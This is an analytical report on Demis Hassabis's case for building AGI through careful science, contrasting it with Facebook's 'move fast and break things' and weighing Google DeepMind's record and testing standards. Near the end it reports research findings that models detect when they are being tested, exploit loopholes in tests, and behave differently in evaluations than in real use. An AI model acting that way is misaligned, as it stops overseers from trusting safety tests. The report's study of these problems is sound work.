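# Demis Hassabis's case for building AGI by the scientific method, and Google DeepMind's record

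## Who is making this argument, and what is it against?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He ran the company, and then Google DeepMind, the larger laboratory that Google formed around it in 2023, until August 2026. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. For years he has argued that researchers should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, the way careful scientists work. He wants them to test, criticise and understand each step before taking the next. He contrasts this with releasing a technology first and repairing it later, an approach known by an old Facebook motto, "move fast and break things".

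Hassabis's own career sits awkwardly with his argument, because he asked for slow, careful science and came to run one of the fastest commercial efforts in AI. In November 2022, the rival company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, which set off a race among AI companies for better models and more users. Google responded with Gemini, a family of AI models and an app built on them, all made by Hassabis's laboratory. By August 2026 the app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to messages to staff that Pichai and Hassabis published together as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). We can ask how good his argument is as advice to people building AGI, and separately how well it describes what his own laboratory did, since the advice could be sound even if Google DeepMind did not follow it.

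### What Hassabis means by AGI

Hassabis defined AGI at Davos in January 2026 in response to a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which the journalist Kantrowitz put to him in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. Altman had told Kantrowitz that AGI was an under-defined term, and that he wished everybody could agree the field had already passed it and was heading for superintelligence. Hassabis replied that AGI had always had a scientific definition, and that he did not want it to become "a marketing term for commercial gain". He defines it as a system that can show all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all".

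He meant the "all" seriously. An AGI would have to be capable of producing a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity, or of founding a new kind of art as Picasso did, where a lesser system would produce pastiche. Solving an equation someone else wrote down would not qualify a system, and neither would solving a hard scientific problem such as predicting protein shapes, which his own laboratory's AlphaFold did. Hassabis adds physical intelligence, the control over a body that athletes have and robots so far lack. He also treats learning as close to a defining feature. To him, "general" means that the system can pick up new knowledge in any domain, whereas the underlying models of early 2026 did not change in response to new information after training.

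By this standard, he thought the systems of January 2026 were nowhere near AGI, which he estimated was five to ten years away. In his August message to staff, he wrote that he felt it was "close at hand". The statements don't strictly conflict, since five years is close for someone who has wanted this since he was a teenager, but his tone had changed considerably in seven months.

Kantrowitz objected that a machine able to do everything on the list would surely count as superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done these things, and he thinks superintelligence begins with what no human brain can do, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions. This seems to answer only half the objection, since no one person has done everything on the list. Einstein, for example, did not paint like Picasso. Hassabis's standard combines what all human brains have achieved, so an AGI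 that met it would be more capable overall than any actual person. A standard that high is hard for a company to claim in its marketing that it has met, which is presumably part of its appeal to him. He also had a commercial interest in setting it high, because he was running a direct competitor of OpenAI at the time and a high standard makes it harder for a rival to get credit for reaching AGI.

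Later in the same conversation, Kantrowitz brought up plans for advertising in chatbots. Hassabis wondered why a company that believed AGI was around the corner would bother with ads, and said that actions speak louder than words. That is a reasonable rule for judging AI companies, including Google DeepMind.

### DeepMind, Google Brain and the people in charge

Hassabis was born in London in 1976. At twelve he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age, according to Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). He made video games in the 1990s and then turned to neuroscience. He showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory, also lose the ability to imagine a rich scene. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, a machine learning researcher who had helped popularise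 the term AGI.

The founders' business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced and published, Hassabis recalled that the plan confused the few British venture capitalists who heard it. He said that by "solve intelligence" the founders meant building AGI and "ideally" also understanding the nature of intelligence along the way. They hoped for both, but on this account only building AGI was essential, and a laboratory can build a system that works very well without knowing why it works. "Everything else" meant above all the big questions of science and medicine.

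DeepMind's founders began with games, because a game is self-contained and has a score, and a program can practise it any number of times without doing damage. The first was Pong, the 1970s bat-and-ball video game. The program received only the screen image, some 20,000 pixels per frame, and had no information about where the ball was or how fast it was moving. For months (Hassabis remembers six, but says it may have been two) it moved its bat erratically and lost 21–0. The founders were taking no salary, and their funding of a couple of million dollars was running out. Hassabis began to wonder whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, which could have been luck, but it went on to win many more points and then whole games.

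The system, called DQN, combined deep learning with reinforcement learning. In deep learning, a neural network finds patterns in raw data. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The same combination led to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis then directed the laboratory to work on protein structure, and he received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the resulting system, AlphaFold.

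DeepMind's work on Pong was convenient as science because nobody could dispute the score and the failures hurt no one. A general assistant used by hundreds of millions of people has neither advantage, which is one reason to be careful about treating early DeepMind as a model for everything that came later.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Google already had an AI research group, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng had started in 2011 to train large neural networks on Google's computers. The two groups stayed separate until April 2023, when Google merged them as Google DeepMind and made Hassabis chief executive.

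Legg stayed on after the merger as chief AGI scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in its early days, started its deep learning team and led work on DQN. He became chief technology officer, and in June 2025 he also became Google's chief AI architect. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) described this new post as leading the company's future AI products. Since August 2026 he has run Google DeepMind as senior vice president. James Manyika joined Google in 2022 as senior vice president for technology and society, and from 2023 he also oversaw Google Research.

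Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google since 2015 and of Alphabet since 2019. In the message announcing Kavukcuoglu's promotion, Pichai told the laboratory's staff they had to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose".

### Where "move fast and break things" comes from

Half of that phrase has a history at Facebook. The company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was using the full motto in public by October 2009, the date Fell gives for one version of it in *As Mark Zuckerberg Turns 30, His 10 Best Quotes as CEO*. By 2012, posters of it were all over the company's campus, according to Fortune's *Inside Facebook* (2012). Zuckerberg gave the best-known explanation in a letter to investors when the company was about to sell shares to the public (*Facebook IPO*, 2012). He argued that most companies slow down as they grow because they come to fear mistakes more than missed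 opportunities, so a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly.

In practice this meant releasing small changes quickly, watching what users did, and then fixing or dropping them. Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had built a testing framework that could try out thousands of versions of the site at once. Even the newest staff were free to take risks. Goldfein (2013), in *Lessons Learned from Breaking Things*, recalled causing a major problem in her fifth week as an engineer and learning from the reaction that Facebook really did regard taking risks as every employee's right.

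There was a serious argument underneath. In an interview for the podcast Masters of Scale (2018), Zuckerberg described the motto as a trade: Facebook would put up with some bugs and flaws in return for learning sooner what its users wanted. With internet software, which a company can change every day, he thought this would beat a year of waiting for feedback, even if some of the releases were poor. The host, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, added that people are bad at predicting their own reactions. Ask them in advance whether they want a service on which others post and label photographs of them, possibly before they have seen the pictures themselves, and most will refuse; yet users, he said, were "super happy" with it. (The example has not aged well. Refusing in advance is also how people protect their privacy.)

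So the motto was in a way an empirical method, since Facebook tested its ideas on a scale that few laboratories could match. Facebook's approach differs from the science Hassabis has in mind mostly in where the tests take place and who suffers when they fail. Facebook ran its experiments on its users, while DeepMind's Pong program failed in an office in London.

Some insiders think outsiders misread the slogan. In *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, Boz compares the company to a hiker who has climbed the nearest peak and sees higher mountains, which he can reach only by first going down into the valley. Facebook was in that position when it served only college students, and opening the site to everyone meant risking the users it had. Boz takes "break things" to mean breaking the company's own comfortable success, and he maintains that this required no sacrifice in quality. That is hard to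 reconcile with Zuckerberg's own account, in which the company accepted bugs in order to move fast.

Facebook gave up the motto "Move fast and break things" in 2014. Zuckerberg told a developers' conference that fixing bugs "was slowing us down", and pointed to a sign with the new motto, "Move fast with stable infra", short for infrastructure (Associated Press, 2014). Facebook still wanted to move fast, and the change had little to do with harm to people outside the company.

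The harms that gave the phrase its bad name came to light later. Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that worked for Donald Trump's campaign, obtained data on millions of Facebook users, according to the 2018 news report *Zuckerberg testimony to Congress*. Time's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence* reported United Nations investigators' finding that social media, which in Myanmar largely meant Facebook, had played a "determining" part in violence against the Rohingya minority. The investigators' full report, examined in Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), called Facebook a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate. In written testimony to Congress in April 2018, reproduced in Barajas's *At Facebook, 'I'm responsible for what happens'* (2018), Zuckerberg conceded that the company had not done enough to prevent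 such uses, or to prevent fake news and foreign interference in elections.

According to Time, a culture of releasing first and fixing later helped Facebook reach 3 billion users and left it entirely unprepared for disinformation, hate speech and incitement to genocide. The link to the motto is plausible. Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?* quotes an early clip in which Zuckerberg tells a lecture hall that it is more useful to make things happen and "apologize later" than to dot every i. But we can't know how a slower Facebook would have turned out, and Zuckerberg himself blamed the failure on too narrow a view of the company's responsibility. A slow company with the same view might have ended up in much the same place.

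The harms that discredited the motto also differed from the bugs it was meant to excuse. A bug makes software fail to do what its engineers intended. When people used Facebook to spread hatred in Myanmar, the site was letting people share things widely, as its engineers had built it to do. An engineer can fix a bug the same afternoon, but no later release can make leaked data private again or undo a massacre. Hoffman came close to this point when he advised entrepreneurs to watch the line "between fixable and fatal", but he drew it between software, which is easy to change, and physical products, which are not.

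Hassabis thinks powerful AI does not belong on the easy side of Hoffman's distinction, although Hoffman's reasoning would put it there because it is software. In January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, told Time, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things."

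## What exactly have Hassabis and his colleagues said?

Hassabis made that remark about two months before Time printed it. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, his interviewer, Billy Perrigo (2025), dated the conversation to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so Hassabis was not complaining about a rival's success. He had been making similar arguments for years, though what he wanted, and from whom, changed considerably between 2017 and 2026.

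### Verification before AGI, 2013–2022

The oldest evidence comes second-hand from Alan Eustace, the Google executive who led a scouting trip to DeepMind in 2013. He told Time that Hassabis wanted to understand the long-term effects on society "before the technology was invented, not after the technology was deployed". Eustace was looking back almost ten years and said he had loved the DeepMind team immediately, so the exact wording shouldn't carry much weight.

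Hassabis made the point in public in January 2017, on a panel about superintelligence at a conference in Asilomar, California, run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* includes a rough transcription. Hassabis suggested that the most capable developers might settle on common safety procedures, or "agree that we should verify these systems, and it's going to take 3 years". Asked for a core challenge, he named coordination. He feared a race in which developers cut corners on safety, because safety work does not make a system more capable and may make it less so.

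The philosopher Nick Bostrom, on the same panel, hoped that whoever was ahead would have enough of a lead to slow down for a few months. That would require only one careful leader, whereas Hassabis's idea required rivals to reach an agreement and keep to it for years.

He went further in March 2022, in DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022), an episode of a podcast the company commissioned. The presenter, Hannah Fry, asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to hit pause at any point. "Potentially," he replied. In excerpts that a listener posted as *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), he said he had always imagined a "gray zone" shortly before AGI, when it might be best to stop pushing the systems' performance, analyse them in minute detail and "maybe even prove things mathematically" about their limits. He wanted the world's greatest minds to work on this together, which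 he called "Avengers assembled". He had already told the mathematician Terence Tao that this was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

Readers of the excerpts soon pointed out gaps in the plan. Hassabis had named some signs of the gray zone's arrival, such as a system producing a new scientific theory that holds up, or choosing its own problem to solve. One reader asked how he could be sure that these signs would come before AGI itself, and early enough to leave time for the proofs, and why the work shouldn't start at once if it mattered so much. Another doubted that Google would let DeepMind stop when a lot of money was at stake. It was also unclear whether Hassabis meant a pause by everyone or only by DeepMind. He had said only "potentially", so he broke no promise by carrying on. But by 2026 he was describing the field as already in the last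 stages of building AGI, and DeepMind had not paused.

In his November 2022 interview with Time, Hassabis compared some in his field to experimentalists, "many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material", and urged competitors to be more careful. This advice was fairly easy for DeepMind to give, since it had no popular chatbot to slow down. But it was making some sacrifice by holding back its own chatbot, Sparrow, while its researchers worked on features such as citing sources. Hassabis was considering only a private test of Sparrow in 2023.

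### Regret about a path not taken, 2025–2026

By 2025 Hassabis was chief executive of the merged laboratory and one of the main competitors himself. In February, during an international AI summit in Paris, he argued in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep safe. He said rules would work only if most nations accepted them, and he was not hopeful, given how the world had handled climate change. Later that year he told Perrigo that researchers had to measure the risks of AGI carefully and deal with them "ahead of time with as much foresight as possible, rather than after the fact".

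Then he began to speak of the careful approach as something already lost. In a Guardian interview, which Crouse (2025) covered in early August in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, he said that if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". This is the wording that the video journalist Cleo Abram read back to him the following year in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*. He did not ask rivals or Google to do anything differently.

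In a conversation for a journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences early in 2026, Hassabis and his colleague Manyika discussed what it means to use AI responsibly (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). Hassabis contrasted the scientific method with a "hacker mentality of building first and asking questions later". He granted that the hacker mentality has its place and is "amazing for progress", but he thought AI too consequential for it.

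The interview with Abram took place around March 2026, almost exactly ten years after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. She asked what the world had gained and lost when ChatGPT pushed Google and Hassabis into consumer products. He gave his fullest account yet of the plan he would have preferred, then explained why it had not happened.

He didn't blame OpenAI. He said language had turned out to be easier than anyone at DeepMind expected. Researchers there had thought they might need up to three more breakthroughs before a machine could handle concepts and abstractions, but the transformer, a neural network design from Google, was enough with some reinforcement learning added. Several laboratories had roughly equivalent systems, and he credited OpenAI with enlarging its own and releasing it to the public. People inside the laboratories were so aware of the systems' flaws, he said, that they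 did not realise outsiders would find uses for them anyway.

That is a striking admission from someone who wishes the technology had stayed in the lab, because it means careful scientists had misjudged something about their own systems that the public discovered very quickly. Hassabis credited the race with other gains too. Progress is faster, and the public can use models perhaps three to six months behind the best in the laboratories. Society can adjust to AI gradually, and he argued that developers cannot fully understand a system until millions of people have tried it. "It's not the way I dreamed about years ago," he concluded, but he said he was a "pragmatic engineer" as well as a scientist and had to deal with the world as he found it. His regret seems genuine, but a company defending early release could take most of its case from this answer.

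### A request for public rules, summer 2026

At Stanford, in the conversation that McDowell published in June 2026, Hassabis said he would have followed the same plan with "a magic wand". This time he went beyond regret, saying that progress was running ahead of understanding because of the race, and that "we need to somehow rebalance that". He wanted some form of government involvement urgently. He knew the usual objection that regulators are too slow for a field with news every week, so he asked for rules that could adapt quickly, with the leading laboratories advising on them.

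Hassabis gave the details in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he signed as chief executive. He wrote that people could solve the technical risks of AI, but only given "the time and space to get this next crucial step right", and that the field and wider society were not giving themselves that time. He proposed a standards body under US government oversight that would test the most capable models before release and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories that make them.

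In October 2026, by then chair of Google DeepMind, he took a milder line. According to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026), he argued for the right balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, a position hardly anyone in the industry would disagree with.

Hassabis was already asking for an agreement among laboratories in 2017, and he asked for international standards in 2025, so his statements over these nine years don't divide neatly into advice, then regret, then a call for rules. The clearer change is in who he thought should act. In 2017 it was the leading developers together, and in March 2022 it was possibly DeepMind. In November 2022 he urged his competitors to be careful, and in the Guardian remark he asked nothing of anyone. By July 2026 he was asking the US government to take the first step. He never announced that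 his own laboratory would slow down regardless of what the others did.

### The five parts of the plan

The plan he described in 2026 has five parts. This report treats them separately because a reader could accept some and reject others, and because the July essay keeps only some of them.

| Part of the plan | To Abram, about March 2026 | At Stanford, published June 2026 | Essay, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
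| Apply the scientific method to the last stages of building AGI | "very carefully, very precisely, very thoughtfully and rigorously" | "rigorous with the scientific method" | "the most rigorous scientific methods" |
| Have the best scientists criticise each other's work | "all the best scientists", collaborating | "the best minds helping critique each other's ideas" | "bringing the best minds together" |
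| Understand each step before taking the next | "making sure each step we understood" | "understanding each step that we took" | A warning that advances are "outpacing our understanding" |
| Accept a long delay | "maybe a decade, even a two decades longer" | "maybe 10 years later" | "time and space", with no number of years |
| Let narrow systems bring benefits meanwhile | "many types of AlphaFolds" | "more AlphaFolds, curing diseases" | Absent |

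The first part is narrower than it sounds, because Hassabis told Abram that he wanted the scientific method for the "latter stages" of building AGI, "which we're in now". On that account, the careful period was meant to cover only those stages and could still begin, so it is a little strange to mourn the plan as a lost opportunity. The July essay, which refers to the next crucial step, is more consistent on this point. At Stanford, he seemed to have a longer period in mind, since he said he would have built AGI "more in a research facility" to begin with.

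For the second part, he compared his ideal to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together. He spelled out only at Stanford that the scientists would criticise each other. The difference between collaboration and criticism matters because people who collaborate closely can share a mistake for years, and an outsider with no stake in the project is more likely to catch it. Critics also need to see the work. In the 2022 interview with Time, Hassabis suggested that AI researchers might soon have to stop publishing their findings openly, because "freeloaders", some of them states, were reading without contributing. He may have had in mind a closed circle in which only members see everything, which would be possible but much less open than ordinary science.

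Understanding each step is the most demanding part of the plan and the least defined. Hassabis seems to have weakened what he means by it over time. In 2017 he spoke of verifying systems for about three years, and in 2022 of mathematical proofs about their limits. In July 2026 he proposed that outside experts get a model up to 30 days before its release and test it for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. A model can pass tests like these without anyone knowing why it behaves as it does. There is a decent reason for the change, since a public body needs something it can check in a month and nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network. But understanding, the third part of the plan, appears in the essay only as a complaint.

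At Stanford, Hassabis said he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year. A ten-year delay would move that to 2040, and the longer delay he mentioned to Abram would move it to 2050. He also believes that AGI, if people build it well, could help cure perhaps all diseases, so by his own reckoning many people would die waiting. He has not explained where the ten or twenty years come from, and they look like guesses. He gave the largest numbers when describing a history that didn't happen, where a delay could harm no one. In the essay, which a government might act on, he mentioned a slowdown only as something the standards body could coordinate if necessary.

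Hassabis's answer to this objection is that patients would not have to wait for AGI, because narrow AI systems, built for one purpose, could be finding treatments in the meantime. AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow system can achieve a lot. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures in the laboratory over some fifty years, and DeepMind then used AlphaFold to predict about 200 million in roughly a year. Hassabis says more than three million researchers now use AlphaFold.

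It is less clear that narrow systems could replace what people hope to get from AGI. Hassabis told Abram that most of the drug research using AlphaFold was still at the basic biology stage. Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company he founded to design drugs with AI, had 18 or 19 drug programmes under way. At Stanford he complained that the field had too few successes like AlphaFold to show the public. He said there should be 20 AlphaFolds, and that people should "actually cure cancer" and stop discussing it hypothetically. These are fair criticisms of his own industry, but they also mean that the fifth part of his plan rests largely on one example.

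However, this is the one part he says he is carrying out. In the transcript closest to his spoken words, he told Abram in their interview that "we still are, I'm still doing this". A tidier transcript omits those words and quotes him as saying that they "could have created" such systems, which makes current work sound like another thing he regrets not doing.

### Other things he means by "scientific method"

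Hassabis uses the phrase for several other ideas, and it is easy to mistake them for the plan.

One of Hassabis's claims is that AI helps scientists make discoveries. In a TED conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, he described AI finding patterns in data too large for a human mind, and scientists then using those patterns to form new hypotheses. He called this "very compatible with the scientific method". It probably is, but the claim concerns what people do with AI once they have it. A company could build a model hastily, with little idea of how it works, and biologists might still discover something with it.

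Another is that scientists should decide carefully whether AGI has arrived. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis turned his general relativity standard into a test by proposing to train a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and see whether it arrives at the theory. He would want several comparable achievements, followed by an exhaustive search for flaws. This is a good scientific proposal because a system could clearly fail the test. But the test would take place after the system had been built, so it doesn't limit how fast anyone builds one.

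He also treats science as a way to win. He told Manyika that AGI might still need a few breakthroughs as large as the transformer, and that Google DeepMind therefore continued to "relentlessly push forward" on both larger models and new ideas. In February he told Fortune (2026), "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will." Science used this way makes a laboratory faster, whereas the plan was meant to use science to slow the laboratories down. The two aims can be compatible for a while, since a strong research group may be both quicker and more careful than a weak one. They conflict when a model is ready to sell and its makers don't yet understand it.

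Hassabis told Perrigo that he was a scientist first and an entrepreneur second, and that he was an entrepreneur "mostly because that's the fastest way to do things".

### What the other leaders say

Of Hassabis's colleagues, Legg comes closest to his position. In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a place for essays and debate about AGI, with Legg, Hassabis and Manyika as directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow its releases of frontier models without pausing them. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg told the Financial Times this was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", and that capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Legg was at least discussing future releases, which Hassabis's regrets do not cover. But he did not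 call for a slowdown himself, and he put no figure on how much slower the laboratories should go.

Manyika has said something weaker still. In their published conversation, he interviewed Hassabis and asked about responsibility, but did not argue for the plan himself. He and the other two directors signed the institute's launch essay, which calls this "a critical moment to ensure we build AGI safely". Someone could agree with that and still want to build AGI by next year. The institute also tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view.

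David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, did not share Hassabis's instinct for proof before progress. In early 2022, in a podcast series that also featured Hassabis, he said that researchers could perhaps give a learning system almost any reward, and that in a complex enough environment "amazing things will happen". He did not guarantee that reinforcement learning could lead all the way to AGI, but he thought the possibility was reason enough to "try really really hard". Silver was proposing to test a hypothesis, which is also a scientific attitude, but his test was to build the system. Some readers of the podcast excerpts were alarmed that he seemed so relaxed about what goals the resulting systems might have.

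Pichai and Kavukcuoglu, who have the most authority over what Google DeepMind now releases, are further from Hassabis's plan. Pichai usually describes Google's approach to AI as "bold and responsible". The phrase doesn't rank boldness against responsibility, and it doesn't commit Google to understanding a model before releasing it or to accepting any delay. When he called on staff in August 2026 to keep moving fast, he emphasised boldness. Kavukcuoglu does not appear to have made any public proposal like Hassabis's.

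## What would building AGI by the scientific method require?

Almost any AI company could say that it works scientifically, because it employs researchers, runs experiments and publishes some of the results. To mean more than that, Hassabis's proposal has to include requirements that a laboratory could fail to meet, and outsiders have to be able to tell when it has failed.

Hassabis has described part of what this would require. In his published conversation with Manyika, he said that using AI responsibly in science means testing strictly and making claims carefully. He also said researchers should use the scientific method to study AI's limits, abilities and risks, choose safeguards based on what they learn, and keep studying those safeguards. This describes good practice inside a laboratory, but it doesn't specify who else can check the work or what result would be bad enough to stop it.

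### How scientists catch their own mistakes

Philosophers have never agreed on a single scientific method, but scientists share several habits, most of which exist because people easily fool themselves.

One habit it would require is predicting results before seeing them. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice what Newton's theory suggested, and British astronomers measured roughly that amount during an eclipse in 1919. The philosopher Karl Popper admired this example because the prediction could easily have failed, whereas someone who explains a result only after seeing it can nearly always find an explanation. Before testing its next model, a laboratory following Einstein's example would write down what the model will be able to do and how it is likely to misbehave.

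Scientists also try to change one thing at a time. Suppose a developer trains a larger model on new data, adds a new safety method, and finds that the model gives fewer dangerous answers. Any of these changes could be responsible. To isolate the safety method's effect, the developer would have to train another version without it, which is expensive and produces nothing to sell.

We learn little from a test if the candidate has already seen the questions. This can easily happen with language models, because the enormous amount of text they are trained on may include the test and its answers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites CASP, the contest in which biologists judged AlphaFold, as an example of how to avoid this problem. CASP entrants have to predict protein structures that nobody has released yet. Another difficulty is that a language model may detect that it is being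 tested even when the questions are new to it.

Other people must then repeat the work. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between getting similar numbers when someone else rebuilds a method and reaching the same conclusion when someone varies the experiment. AI research can do fairly well at both, but two teams' versions of the same learning algorithm often perform quite differently. Hardly any outsiders have the data and computing power to rebuild a frontier model, so most can at best repeat the tests, if they know what the tests were.

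Critics need to know that too, but openness can conflict with safety, since a full account of how a model helped testers plan an attack would also help attackers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers would normally publish everything needed to repeat a test. If that was too dangerous, they would show it to independent reviewers in confidence. If that was impossible too, they could describe the result but could not use it to argue that a model was safe to release. This seems fair, because a company could keep its secrets but would get less credit for evidence that nobody else had seen.

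Stopping is probably the hardest scientific habit for an AI company to adopt, because the company may have to give up a product, not just a hypothesis as a scientist usually would. In a large medical trial, an independent committee often reviews the results as they come in and can end the trial under rules that the researchers wrote before treating the first patient. The researchers write the rules that early because people who have already seen a bad result tend to find reasons why it doesn't count.

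AI developers have a version of these rules in "if-then" commitments, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) highlights as a practical approach. If a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, its developer takes a particular step, such as adding safeguards or halting the release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts remain voluntary.

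### Five criteria

From these habits we can draw five criteria for judging a laboratory from outside.

1. Understanding before the next step. Before it builds a more capable model, the laboratory can explain the current one well enough to predict in writing how it will behave in new situations, and the predictions mostly come true.
2. Testing before release. The laboratory finishes its tests for serious harm before the public gets the model, uses questions the model has not seen, and states how uncertain the results are.
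3. Outside checking. People who do not answer to the laboratory test the model, with enough time and access to find something embarrassing and the freedom to talk about it.
4. Publication. The laboratory publishes its methods and results, including the bad ones, in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Where that would be dangerous, it shows the details to independent reviewers.
5. A stated condition for stopping. The laboratory announces in advance what result would make it delay, withdraw or stop developing a model, and it does so when it gets that result.

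Controlled comparison isn't on the list because it doesn't distinguish Hassabis's approach from Facebook's. Zuckerberg's engineers used it extensively to learn which version of their site users preferred, without necessarily learning why or how else that version affected them.

The first criterion, prediction, requires little understanding. Babylonian astronomers could predict eclipses without knowing what caused them, and a laboratory might likewise predict a model's behaviour from past trends with little idea how the model works. Hassabis used to want more, including mathematical proofs. But outsiders can at least check predictions, and a laboratory that can't predict its model's behaviour shouldn't claim to understand it.

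None of the five requirements involves an agreement with rivals or a delay of ten or twenty years. A laboratory that met them all in six months would be doing what Hassabis asked for, sooner than he expected.

### Does an "engineering science" have to build first?

In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis called AI "an engineering science" that combines creative and scientific work with engineering. He also described AI itself as an object worth studying, almost a new field. Unlike a planet, a chatbot has to be built before anyone can study it.

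Working systems can overturn researchers' expectations, as they did for DeepMind's researchers on language, and this is a good reason to build them. Engineering has often come before theory. Steam engines pumped water out of British mines from 1712, but the theory of what limits their efficiency began only in 1824 with the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who would have had little to theorise about without existing engines.

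But the same fact can support opposite policies. A cautious person can say that every new model is an unexamined specimen, so its makers should examine it before they make another. Someone in a hurry can say that worries about the next model are speculation until it exists, so the quickest way to learn about it is to build it. The second argument works equally well for every model up to and including AGI, which is what makes it dangerous. It can never give anyone a reason to stop. (Boilers went on exploding and killing people long after Carnot.)

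The argument establishes that researchers need some system to study, but it gives them no reason to sell that system or to start on a larger one before they have finished studying it. They can also learn a good deal from small models, though some abilities and problems may appear only in large ones. So when a laboratory defends its pace by calling AI an engineering science, we should look at what it does once a model is running. If most of the staff move straight on to the successor, they built the model for some purpose other than studying it.

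### Can the public do the testing?

Hassabis told Abram that "millions of smart people trying things out" will reveal things a company missed, however good its own testing is. This sounds a lot like Zuckerberg's case for releasing early and learning from users. Hassabis's point is correct, as simple arithmetic shows.

If a laboratory runs 10,000 independent tests of a model and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A model with failure rate p passes every test with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. If the rate were any higher, the laboratory would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Over a billion uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce about 300,000 failures.

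The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but we can't learn that from the tests. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses would go undetected in 10,000 tests about nine times out of ten, then occur about 10,000 times in a billion uses. The Gemini app would reach a billion uses in little more than a month even if each of its users opened it only once a month. If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. To lower that limit to one failure in a billion uses, a laboratory would need about three billion tests without a failure, which is more than an in-house team could run by hand.

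Medicine has the same problem and deals with it without moving fast and breaking things. A trial with 3,000 patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. They still require trials first, even though public use would reveal the side effects anyway. The company tests the drug on volunteers who know they are in an experiment, first a few dozen, then hundreds, then thousands, and each stage depends on the results of the last.

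This suggests that wide use counts as a further stage of testing only if the developer has already done the tests it could do in private, lets people in gradually, looks for faults systematically and can withdraw the model. Otherwise, the developer is just releasing the model first and repairing it later. Hassabis never said that public use made careful testing unnecessary.

Developers may also be able to learn from users without exposing them to an untested model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes taking real conversations from a recent product, removing the users' identities, and using the conversations to test a new model before its release. This gives testers a much better sample of what people actually ask. But only a company with a popular product can do this, and old conversations can't show what people will attempt once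 a model can do something new.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The figure of 3 in 10,000 holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does outside them. Rewording one question 10,000 times would not produce independent tests.

Bengio and colleagues report that this last condition has become harder to meet. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

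Safety tests can make models look worse than they are in real use, which is the opposite of the error people fear. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. The models were acting as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and the study looked at how they responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

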